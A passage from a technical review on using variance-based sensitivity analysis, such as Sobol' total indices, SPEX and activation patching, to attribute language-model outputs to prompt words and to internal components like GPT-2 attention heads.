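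The total index clearly outperforms the plain gradient, but not the corrected versions of it. On deletion, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient each did better than the total index on three of the four networks in the study. The total index took 6.4 seconds per image, about half as long as RISE but 200 times as long as a plain gradient. Cutting the number of runs from 3,936 to 492 still gave a usable result. The deletion score on ResNet50V2 (lower is better) rose from 0.121 to 0.151, which was still better than the plain gradient's 0.174.

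Explanations that scored well on benchmarks were not always useful to people. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that such heat maps helped users spot biases in simple cases but gave them little help in complex ones. One reason Fel considers is that a heat map shows where the important evidence is but not what the network detects there.

### Masking concepts in a text

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies the same index to concepts instead of regions. It studies text classifiers, including RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and LSTMs, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

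Jourdan and colleagues first collect sentences or whole texts that the classifier assigns to one class, and record the last layer's activations in a table $A$ with one row per text. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates $A$ as the product $UW^\top$ of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, a direction in the activations that recurs across texts, and each entry of $U$ is the amount of one concept in one text. Random masks shrink the entries of $U$, and the rest of the network computes its output from the altered activations. Jansen's formula then gives each concept's total index. To find out what a concept means, they remove words or clauses one at a time and measure how much of the concept disappears.

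Only the part of the network after the last layer has to run for each mask, so sampling takes very little computation. But if that part is a single linear layer and the output is a logit, the concepts can't interact, and input-times-gradient ranks them in the same order as the total index. Sampling has an advantage over input-times-gradient only if the classifier's last steps are nonlinear.

A later thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (Jourdan, 2024), uses the indices to make a model's embeddings less biased. A method called TaCo finds the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute and deletes them from the embeddings. This tests an importance score better than checking whether the list of concepts looks plausible, because deleting the wrong concepts would leave the bias in place.

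### A two-word example

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not good", and hiding words changes its score as follows.

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | 3 |
| both | −3 |

If all four masks are equally likely, the average score is −0.25 and the variance is 4.69. Adding "not" lowers the score by 1 if "good" is hidden and by 6 if it is visible, or by 3.5 on average. Adding "good" raises the score by 3 if "not" is hidden and lowers it by 2 if it is visible. Its average effect is only 0.5, although it changes the score by at least 2 in both cases.

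To get the variance shares, let $z$ be 1 for a visible word and −1 for a hidden one. The table is then the same as the formula

$$f = -0.25 - 1.75\,z_{\text{not}} + 0.25\,z_{\text{good}} - 1.25\,z_{\text{not}}\,z_{\text{good}}.$$

With both words visible, this gives −0.25 − 1.75 + 0.25 − 1.25 = −3, as it should. The four numbers are the Fourier coefficients of the score over the masks. Each product of $z$'s averages to zero, has variance 1, and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variance of the score is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant.

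| Term | Coefficient | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" alone | −1.75 | 3.0625 | 0.653 |
| "good" alone | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.013 |
| the two together | −1.25 | 1.5625 | 0.333 |

The total index of "not" is 0.653 + 0.333, or 0.987 before rounding, and that of "good" is 0.347. By its first-order index "good" looks irrelevant, while its total index shows that it takes part in a third of the variance. For any number of words, if $F(S)$ is the coefficient for a group of words $S$, the total index is

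$$T_i = \frac{\sum_{S \ni i} F(S)^2}{\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} F(S)^2}.$$

In this example, any explanation that gives each word one score and adds the scores up can account for at most two thirds of the variance, because the sum has no term for the joint effect of the two words. This limit also applies to gradient scores.

### Finding interactions among a thousand words

A prompt of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ Fourier coefficients, far too many to compute. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve only a few words each. Their algorithm finds the large ones without trying every combination:

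1. Choose 256 masks by a random rule that sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives the sum of the coefficients in each group. If a group has just one large coefficient, the sum is close to it, but it isn't yet clear which words it belongs to.
2. Run the same masks again with some words switched, so that visible words become hidden and hidden ones visible. Switching a word reverses the sign of every coefficient that involves it. In the two-word example, switching "good" reverses 0.25 and −1.25 but leaves −1.75 alone. After enough switches, the pattern of reversals identifies the words.
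3. Subtract the coefficients found so far. A group that had two large coefficients may now have one, so repeat the search until nothing new turns up.

An error-correcting code, like those that protect digital messages from noise, determines which words to switch, so the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of words. Kang and colleagues use three sets of masks, which takes 27,648 runs for a prompt with 37 to 92 inputs and 43,008 for one with 974 to 1,992. The method is wasteful for very short prompts. With 14 words, it would use 21,504 runs, although only 16,384 masks are possible.

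They tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For Llama, the score was how likely the model was to give its original answer. They judged each explanation by $R^2$, the share of the output's variance it predicts over 10,000 new random masks. $R^2$ is negative when an explanation does worse than always guessing the average. The Banzhaf value in the table is a word's average effect over all masks (−3.5 for "not" in the example). SHAP estimates Shapley values of the output itself.

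| Text | Inputs | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on a paragraph | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Questions on a paragraph | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| Questions on several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
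| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The Banzhaf column also estimates the sum of the first-order indices, because the best possible sum of separate scores explains exactly the first-order share of the variance. That share is 84% for short film reviews but only 38% for questions on 8 to 15 sentences, which leaves about 62% for interactions in those questions. This fits the task, because the questions combine facts from different sentences, and hiding one fact can make the others useless.

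SHAP's negative scores are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because its fitting procedure gives the most weight to masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing, while the test uses masks that hide about half. Much of the advantage of SPEX comes from modeling interactions between pairs of words or sentences. In film reviews of 32 to 63 words, a method that tries every pair scored 0.90, compared with 0.93 for SPEX. On questions with 32 to 63 sentences, the pairwise method scored slightly higher than SPEX (0.59 to 0.57), but it becomes too slow for longer texts.

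The interactions can be easy to interpret. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word a single score rate "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX finds the double negative. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and the model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that the two mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, as if it were answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

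*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs to about a tenth by using a further regularity in the coefficients. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they can pick up one word first and then add another. The method runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest, of which about 200 are enough. For $n$ inputs it uses between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs. Computing the total indices from the coefficients takes no further runs. Butler and colleagues call the numerator of $T_i$ "influence" and list it among the scores they can compute.

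Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a method that fits one score per input. ProxySPEX saves proportionally less time than model runs, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The results provide little evidence about the effect of model size. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model that SPEX used.

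The evidence for the regularity comes only from DistilBERT and CLIP. In these models, dropping a word from a group with a large coefficient leaves another group with a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. Butler and colleagues also built artificial functions that lack this property, where five inputs matter together but no smaller group does, and the trees did badly on them. The term $5X_2X_3$ in the previous section is a two-input example, since neither input has any effect on average. ProxySPEX may therefore be weakest on interactions that gradients and first-order indices also miss.

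### Changing values and words instead of hiding them

Hiding an input is a drastic change. Two recent methods make smaller ones.

*SensX* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2026) adapts Morris screening to explain a single prediction without gradients, training data or a baseline input. On an artificial task where two features determine the output and the pair differs from input to input, SensX picked the right two 95% of the time, compared with 58% for the best version of integrated gradients or SHAP. The other case studies are an image transformer with more than 150,000 inputs, classifiers of single cells, and a system that analyzes gene activity in tissue. None is a language model, and Morris screening doesn't carry over directly to words, because it changes inputs in steps and there is no natural step from "good" to another word.

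Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use similar words as the steps. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces one token with each of its nearest neighbors in an embedding space. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they sample many answers before and after the change and convert each answer to a vector that represents its meaning. They compare the two sets using the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the sets minus the average distances within each set. If the average distance is 0.30 between the sets and 0.20 and 0.22 within them, the energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.22 = 0.18. They use a significance test to assess whether chance could explain the difference.

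Rauba and colleagues' method works for models that people can use only through an online service, and it measures whole answers instead of one logit. But it is a one-at-a-time method, so it can't detect interactions. They define sensitivity as the limit as changes get smaller, which makes it a derivative, and they approximate it without a gradient. They leave dividing up the variance to future work.

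Rauba and colleagues applied it to seven models, from the small SmolLM to GPT-4. The models' rankings of the tokens barely agreed, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 and just 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They take this as proof that the method detects real differences between models, but noise could produce the same result. In their medical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and rankings of words that hardly matter would disagree even between two copies of one model. Comparing repeated rankings from the same model would help settle this.

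### How do these methods compare with gradients?

The direct comparison is a small part of the study by Fel and colleagues. They trained an LSTM and fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, explained 1,000 sentences with each method, and removed up to 20 words from each sentence in order of importance. As before, lower scores are better.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.684 | 0.541 |
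| Input-times-gradient | 0.682 | 0.529 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.682 | 0.541 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |
| Total index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Signed total index | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |

The total index beats the best gradient method by only 0.020 on BERT and 0.006 on the LSTM. Adding a sign to the index helps much more, but the sign comes from removing one word at a time, and that method scores even higher by itself. The table has no random ranking for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the gradient methods found anything useful. Jourdan and colleagues cite this comparison as a reason for linking concepts to words by removing single words rather than by calculating variance shares a second time.

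Fel and colleagues blame their masks, which removed half of the words on average and therefore often deleted the words that determined the prediction. When the masks removed only about 5% of the words, the score on BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as the score from removing one word at a time. The two-word example shows why the results converge. The last column gives the squared effect of removing each word from the full phrase, divided by the sum of both squared effects.

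| | Half of words hidden | 5% of words hidden | One word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index of "not" | 0.987 | 0.918 | 0.9 |
| Total index of "good" | 0.347 | 0.114 | 0.1 |
| Share due to the interaction | 0.333 | 0.032 | – |

When masks remove only a few words, they rarely remove any given pair together, so the interaction between those two words adds almost nothing to the variance. With masks that stay close to the original text, a variance-based measure therefore differs little from a simpler test.

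No one seems to have compared these methods with gradient explanations on a model that writes text. Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX includes a gradient method among its baselines, and Rauba and colleagues didn't compare their method with any other. If gradient scores were added up to predict the model's output on a masked prompt, they couldn't do better than the best sum of separate scores, so on the shortest article questions their $R^2$ could be at most about 0.38. But this limit applies to predicting outputs on heavily masked prompts, and it doesn't imply that gradients would be worse at finding the words that matter in the full prompt.

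### Are masked prompts a fair test?

The main objection to all the masking methods is that a prompt with random holes is unlike anything in the model's training data. Huang and Chan (2026) explain in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the model may process a masked prompt differently from the full one, so its output may be poor evidence of how it processed the original. This objection is especially serious for masks that hide each word with probability one half. For a prompt of 100 words, the chance that such a mask leaves 90 or more visible is about 1.5 in $10^{17}$. The index is local to the prompt only in the sense that the masked texts use its words, because the model almost never receives anything close to the full prompt.

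Deletion tests have the same weakness, which may bias them toward masking methods over gradients even if both are equally accurate about the original prompt. The tests use text with parts removed, which is also what masking methods learn from, while a gradient describes the model at the full text.

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that hides each word at random, with a probability that depends on its importance score, instead of removing the top-ranked words. Huang and Chan found that a method may do better on this test only because its scores let the model receive more text. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. If the scores are the probabilities of keeping each word, the test keeps half of the words on average for the first method and a third for the second. Huang and Chan raise each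 method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen target, which in this case makes the two methods identical. This makes the comparison fairer, but the prompts are no more natural, because the test still replaces each hidden word's embedding with zeros.

They also offer a version that keeps the attention weights from the original prompt, so that a missing word can't redirect the model's attention. This keeps the computation closer to the original but ignores any effect a word has through attention. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, their own gradient method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed important words, but no method outperformed the others when the test kept only those words.

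Another option is to replace words with plausible alternatives instead of hiding them. ReAGent, also by Zhao and Shan, generates the replacements with RoBERTa, and Rauba and colleagues use neighboring words for a similar purpose. The text then looks more natural, but replacing "good" with "great" tests whether the exact word matters, while hiding it tests whether the model needs a word like it at all. Replacements that fit their context also depend on the other words, so the inputs are no longer independent and the variance shares need not add up to 1.

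Hiding whole sentences or documents leaves the remaining text readable and is detailed enough for many questions about long prompts. Researchers can also use masks only to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses on ordinary text. Kang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B, which answered the altered trolley problem correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX indicated that many words in the final sentence, a remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever, were steering the model away from the right answer. The remark should, if anything, make the right answer easier. Deleting the whole sentence, which leaves a normal prompt, raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%.

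## Can variance-based measures show which internal components matter?

Variance-based measures can rank a model's internal components, but the main study to try this still changes one component at a time, so it loses the chief advantage of a global analysis. Studies that change several components together find large interactions in GPT-2 small, most clearly between the attention heads that copy a name and the heads that back them up. Few of these studies measure shares of variance, and there is little evidence from larger models.

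### Activation patching is a one-at-a-time analysis

In earlier sections, we judged gradients by how well they match activation patching. But even an exact patching result can be a poor measure of importance, because patching also changes one component at a time. Saltelli and others criticized this practice in climate and engineering models.

Suppose two heads can each supply the right name, and the output is 1 if at least one works and 0 otherwise. Removing just one head leaves the output at 1, so patching gives both a score of zero. Suppose instead that the heads form a chain, so the output is 1 only if both work. The table compares the two cases. For the total index, each head is on or off at random with equal probability.

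| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one head | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Total index of each head | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The total index detects backup components that patching misses. But it can't distinguish a backup from a link in a chain, because its value is the same for both.

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. On the IOI task, Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that mostly take on this role when the name movers are disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did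 1.9 times as much damage as the summed effects of removing each head alone.

The direction of patching can also greatly change a head's measured effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every head of GPT-2 small in both directions, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Copying the clean activation of head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Copying its corrupted activation into the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect.

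Let $Y(r, m)$ be the score when the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$ and the head has its activation from prompt $m$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The gap between the two results is then

$$[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)] - [Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)],$$

which is the interaction between the head and everything else in the model. For this head it is −2.281. In the language of sensitivity analysis, the two directions are one-at-a-time tests from two opposite nominal points, and neither test visits the states in between.

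Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the head's activation moves, how far the rest of the model moves, and the largest curvature in between. The two directions should therefore rank heads similarly when the prompts are similar, and they do. The rank correlation between the directions was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15.

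Each direction of patching finds heads that the other misses or ranks lower. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run ranked the name movers and their closest backups highly but missed most of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads have little effect unless later heads use their output. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run found all nine, but four backups that had ranked between 4th and 12th fell to between 15th and 128th.

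### Swapping an activation and deleting it

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, put two kinds of intervention on a Sobol'-style variance scale. They treat each attention layer and each MLP layer as one group, which gives 24 groups in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The score $Y$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. For each group, the method has four steps:

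1. Pick a prompt, and pick a donor at random from the ten prompts most similar to it. Similarity depends on the score and on how much each layer adds directly to the logits.
2. Replace the group's output at the last position with its output on the donor prompt, let the later layers recompute, and record the new score.
3. Run the original prompt again with zeros in place of the group's output.
4. Repeat this for 500 pairs of prompts and average the squared changes.

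The two indices are

$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

The first index has the form of Jansen's formula for the total index, with the donor's activation as the new value. Guo and colleagues subtract the second index from the first. If the difference is positive, wrong information does more harm than no information, and they conclude that the group carries content specific to the prompt. If it is negative, they conclude that later layers need the group's output mainly to work normally.

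The tests covered factual recall, IOI and induction (continuing a repeated sequence). On factual recall, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, 0.181, about four times that of the next group. The same layer ranked 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the logits and 13th by AtP*, the corrected form of attribution patching. In one example, the model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st place to 95th.

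To find out what kind of content the layer carries, they chose donors that shared either the subject of the fact or the relation. When donors shared neither, the index was 0.214. Sharing the subject lowered it only to 0.172, while sharing the relation lowered it to 0.081. But in attention layer 9 (counting from 0), sharing the subject lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.014, and sharing the relation hardly changed it. So the early layer seems to carry mostly the relation, and the late one mostly the subject.

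Guo and colleagues also tested whether the early layer's effect passes through later layers or goes straight to the output. After the swap, they held the late attention and MLP layers at their original outputs. This removed 82% of the mean squared change in the score, most of it through the late MLP layers.

On IOI, the method's results largely match those of older methods. Attention layer 9, which contains two of the three name movers, has the largest positive difference between the two indices, and it also ranks near the top by AtP* and direct contributions. The first MLP layer's difference is negative on IOI, so its role depends on the task.

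### Is the first MLP layer a discovery?

The result for factual recall is less surprising than it appears from the rankings. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's outputs whatever the task. When Wang and colleagues disabled MLP layers one by one on IOI, only disabling the first had much effect. This layer also works largely as an extension of the embedding, so its output at the last position should depend heavily on the last word. Replacing that output in the Yahoo example may do little more than turn "owned by" into "owned in". That would also explain why donors with the same relation do less harm, since their prompts often end in the same word.

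The swap may not be essential to the finding either. Guo and colleagues also replaced each group's output with its average over all prompts. When they squared the resulting changes, the first MLP layer again ranked highest, at 0.103 against 0.027 for the next group. Their zero-ablation ranking, at least in a later pruning test, averages the signed drop in the score, so prompts on which a group helps can cancel prompts on which it hurts. Squaring prevents this, as it does for derivative-based measures. Cancellation between prompts can't explain why AtP* ranks the layer low, because Guo and colleagues took absolute values before averaging over prompts. But straight-line estimates are known to be unreliable for this layer.

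Squaring also gives a few strongly affected prompts a lot of weight. The layer's index was 0.93 for prompts about who owns something, such as the Yahoo example, but it exceeded 0.10 for only half of the 22 relations with enough prompts.

Other controls weaken the idea that the index measures content. Matched donors gave an index of 0.181 and random donors from the same task gave 0.202, so matching made no clear difference. Donors from the IOI task gave 0.196. Replacing the layer's output with random noise, which contains no information about any fact, still gave 0.101, more than half the value from matched donors.

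The difference between the two indices has a further problem, because the scaling favors the swap. Suppose that a group's contribution to the score varies from prompt to prompt with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the later layers are linear. The mean squared changes are then:

| Replacement for the group's output | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| Output from an unrelated prompt | $2\sigma^2$ |
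| Zeros | $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ |
| Average output | $\sigma^2$ |

Dividing by twice the variance is right for the swap, which compares two random draws, but zero is a fixed value. A positive difference therefore shows only that $\sigma^2$ is larger than $\mu^2$. If $\mu$ is zero, the swap index is twice the zero index even in this simple linear case, and Guo and colleagues report a ratio of 2.31 for the first MLP layer. They also check that the difference stays positive when they replace outputs with averages instead of zeros, but in the linear case this check cannot fail, because $2\sigma^2$ is always larger than $\sigma^2$.

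In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer has the highest swap index. Zeroing that layer does even more harm than swapping it, so by the method's rule it isn't a content channel. The first MLP layer does qualify as one, with a swap index 5.4 times its zero index, but its effect is smaller. Early layers therefore matter on this task in both models, but the layer that matters most differs.

### How far is the swap index from a true Sobol' index?

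A Sobol' index assumes independent inputs, while each layer of a transformer computes its output from the layers before it. Guo and colleagues bound the resulting error:

$$|ST - ST^*| \le \frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

Here $ST^*$ is the index the model would have if the groups' activations were independent, $B$ is the largest possible size of the output, and $v_0$ is a lower limit on the output's variance in that case. The interchange error $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ measures how far a real swap is from changing only one group. The dependence error $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$ measures the effect of dependence among the activations. Choosing donors carefully can reduce only the interchange error.

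The bound is useful only if both errors are very small. Even with perfect swaps, a dependence error of a tenth of $v_0$ would allow the index to be wrong by 0.3, more than the first MLP layer's whole score. Guo and colleagues checked the bound on a small artificial network, where they could calculate both errors.

Their clamping test suggests that the first error is large in GPT-2. A true Sobol' index is computed by changing one input while holding the others fixed, but here the later layers respond to the swap. When the late layers were held at their original outputs, only 18% of the mean squared change remained, which would reduce the first MLP layer's index from 0.181 to about 0.03. The larger number may well be more useful, because later layers do respond when the model runs normally, but it is the effect of patching expressed on a variance scale rather than a share of the variance.

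An estimate above 1 is a warning sign, because no input can account for more than all of the variance. It suggests that the intervention has pushed the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, or that the sample is too noisy. In GPT-2 small, 3 of 72 estimates were above 1, all in the first layer. One was for the first MLP layer on induction, where a swap moved the right word from 1st place to 3,408th in one example. An estimate below 1 can also be wrong, but its value doesn't reveal the error, as when the true index is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.3.

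The main limitation is that the method still varies each group alone, so it can't separate a group's own effect from its interactions. A pruning test by Guo and colleagues shows why this matters. They kept only the top-ranked groups, replaced the others with zeros at the last position, and measured how much of the logit difference remained on factual recall.

| Groups kept | Swap ranking | Zero-ablation ranking | Random groups |
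|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 76.4% | 63.6% | 40.0% |

The swap ranking does best at every size, and it leads by a wide margin with two groups. But keeping two more groups makes the result much worse, so not every group in the ranking simply adds something useful.

### Changing many components at once

Shapley values can score a component across many combinations of components. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) computes them for attention heads by switching the heads on and off with gates. These values divide the model's performance among the heads, whereas the Shapley effects described earlier divide variance.

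An exact calculation needs every combination of heads, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) therefore samples random orders of the heads. It stops following an order once fewer than half of the heads remain, and stops sampling a head once it is clear whether the head helps or hurts. Both rules save a lot of computation, but the first leaves out states with most of the heads missing, where a backup could matter most.

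Another approach removes random subsets of components and estimates a score for each one from the results. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) did this for an image classifier. The scores predicted the effects of removing new subsets with an average correlation above 0.75 for most subset sizes up to 40% of the components. A correlation of 0.75 means separate scores account for about 56% of the variance in those effects, and interactions may explain some of the rest. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to find interactions between attention heads, within a layer and across layers.

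Interactions can reverse the sign of an effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in corrupted activations for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

When the set of heads is small, every combination can be tested. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, ran all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. They recorded how much each head improves the prediction when the other nine are absent, and the smallest and largest improvement it makes in any combination. A head's redundancy is its improvement alone minus its smallest improvement, and its synergy is its largest improvement minus its improvement alone.

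In the two-head example, a backup has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, while a link in a chain has a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1, so these measures distinguish two cases that the total index does not. In GPT-2 small, head 6 in layer 9, one of the three name movers, made the prediction worse in its least favorable combination but improved it in others. The drawback is that the smallest and largest improvements each come from a single combination out of 512, which may be a very unnatural state of the model.

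### Finding backups after removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues' method takes far fewer runs, provided the researcher already knows the main heads, in this case the name movers. For each remaining head, they measure the effect of removing it from the intact model and from the model without the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This growth captures every interaction between a head and the removed group without the need to list each one.

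On IOI, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing single heads from the intact model and 67% for AtP*. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen so that their removal did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. A gradient version that compared the same two states did almost as well as actually removing heads, at 93.8%. Gradients therefore miss these backups mainly because researchers compute them in the intact model, and better approximations in that model would not solve the problem.

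Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. In tests on four kinds of heads, the ranking's average correlation with how much each head compensated was only 0.12. Heads selected with the ranking did better than random ones in all eight other models, but better than the next most obvious candidates in only five.

Even in GPT-2 small, whether a head counts as a "backup" depends on how it is measured. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the documented backup heads had about the same total effect whether or not the name mover heads were working. Other backups had a larger effect when the name movers weren't working. For example, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

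### Redundancy or a chain?

Researchers sometimes describe components as redundant when removing them together does less damage than the sum of their separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports this for AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, where removing selected heads and MLP neurons together had an effect 24% smaller than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the same pattern in 94.1% of 5,000 cases in a biology model, where removing three features together had 59% of the summed effect on average.

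The two-head example suggests that the medical and biology models may contain chains rather than backups. Removing both heads does more damage than the sum of the separate effects if one head backs up the other (1 compared with 0), but less if they form a chain (1 compared with 2), because the first removal already breaks the chain. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs, each made up of a head that detects the repeated name and a head that uses this information. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in every pair, as expected for a chain. The medical result is also a single, unreplicated measurement, and the other medical models in that study showed much smaller interactions.

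### Important for one task or for every task?

Removing many components together can also test whether a set of important components is specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used a form of integrated gradients to find the top 10% of heads and MLP layers for each of 1,000 examples, and kept those that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. For most tasks, removing this set did more harm than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers.

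But removing the set for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much. On average, a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more when its own set was removed. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points, which is still modest. The sets overlap heavily because they contain many of the same MLP layers, which make up over 90% of the integrated-gradients sets in the two Gemma-2 models.

Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on any one example recurred across the task's examples. The choice of method also had a surprisingly large effect. For the same task, the two methods found sets of heads and MLP layers that overlapped less than the sets integrated gradients found for two different tasks.

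## Which sensitivity tools carry over to large language models, and at what cost?

One-at-a-time tests already work on large language models, and so do emulators trained on masked prompts. Direct estimates of variance shares are practical mainly for a few dozen groups of inputs, and the tools for inputs that depend on each other are not ready. The number of model runs is one difficulty. Another is that a sensitivity analysis needs a range of alternatives for every input, and a prompt doesn't specify one.

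### Is explaining a model a kind of sensitivity analysis?

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that explaining a machine learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, because both describe how a system's output responds to its inputs. They also list ideas that machine learning researchers reinvented. Partial dependence plots, which reached machine learning in 2001, use much the same idea as the decomposition behind variance shares, which dates back to Hoeffding's work in 1948. Sensitivity analysts had also been grouping inputs for decades before machine learning researchers started doing so.

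In their account, machine learning is a chain of functions. Training settings and data produce a model. The model, a dataset and the settings of an explanation method then produce an explanation. A researcher can study any link in this chain. To study the last one, they could vary the baseline of integrated gradients and measure how much the scores change. This would be a sensible routine check for language models, since the accuracy of attribution patching can depend heavily on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

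Sensitivity analysts also state their purpose first, such as ranking the influential inputs or finding inputs they can safely hold constant, and then pick a measure that suits it. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that in machine learning, the method often determines what "importance" means. This part of the argument applies unchanged to language models, but that doesn't guarantee that the same tools will work on them.

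### Where the analogy breaks

Nobody can give a plausible range for a prompt, as experts can for a climate model's parameter, and the choice of range affects the results. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared two small edits, changing capitals ("Answer" to "ANSWER") and adding symbols (":" to "::"). Nine of ten ordinary models were more sensitive to added symbols, while five of six mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive to changed capitals. The mix of edits in a test could therefore affect which of two models looks more sensitive.

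The inputs also depend on each other. Words constrain their neighbors, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that modelers can reasonably run a physical model at any combination of settings, because its equations should still hold there. Training data may include nothing near many combinations of inputs, so a trained model's output there may not reflect anything real. That output still shows what the model does, which is a good reason to study strange inputs when looking for faults but a weaker one when explaining an ordinary answer. For some methods, a partial remedy is to compute derivatives or elementary effects only where training data are plentiful, but those regions are much easier to identify for a table of numbers than for text.

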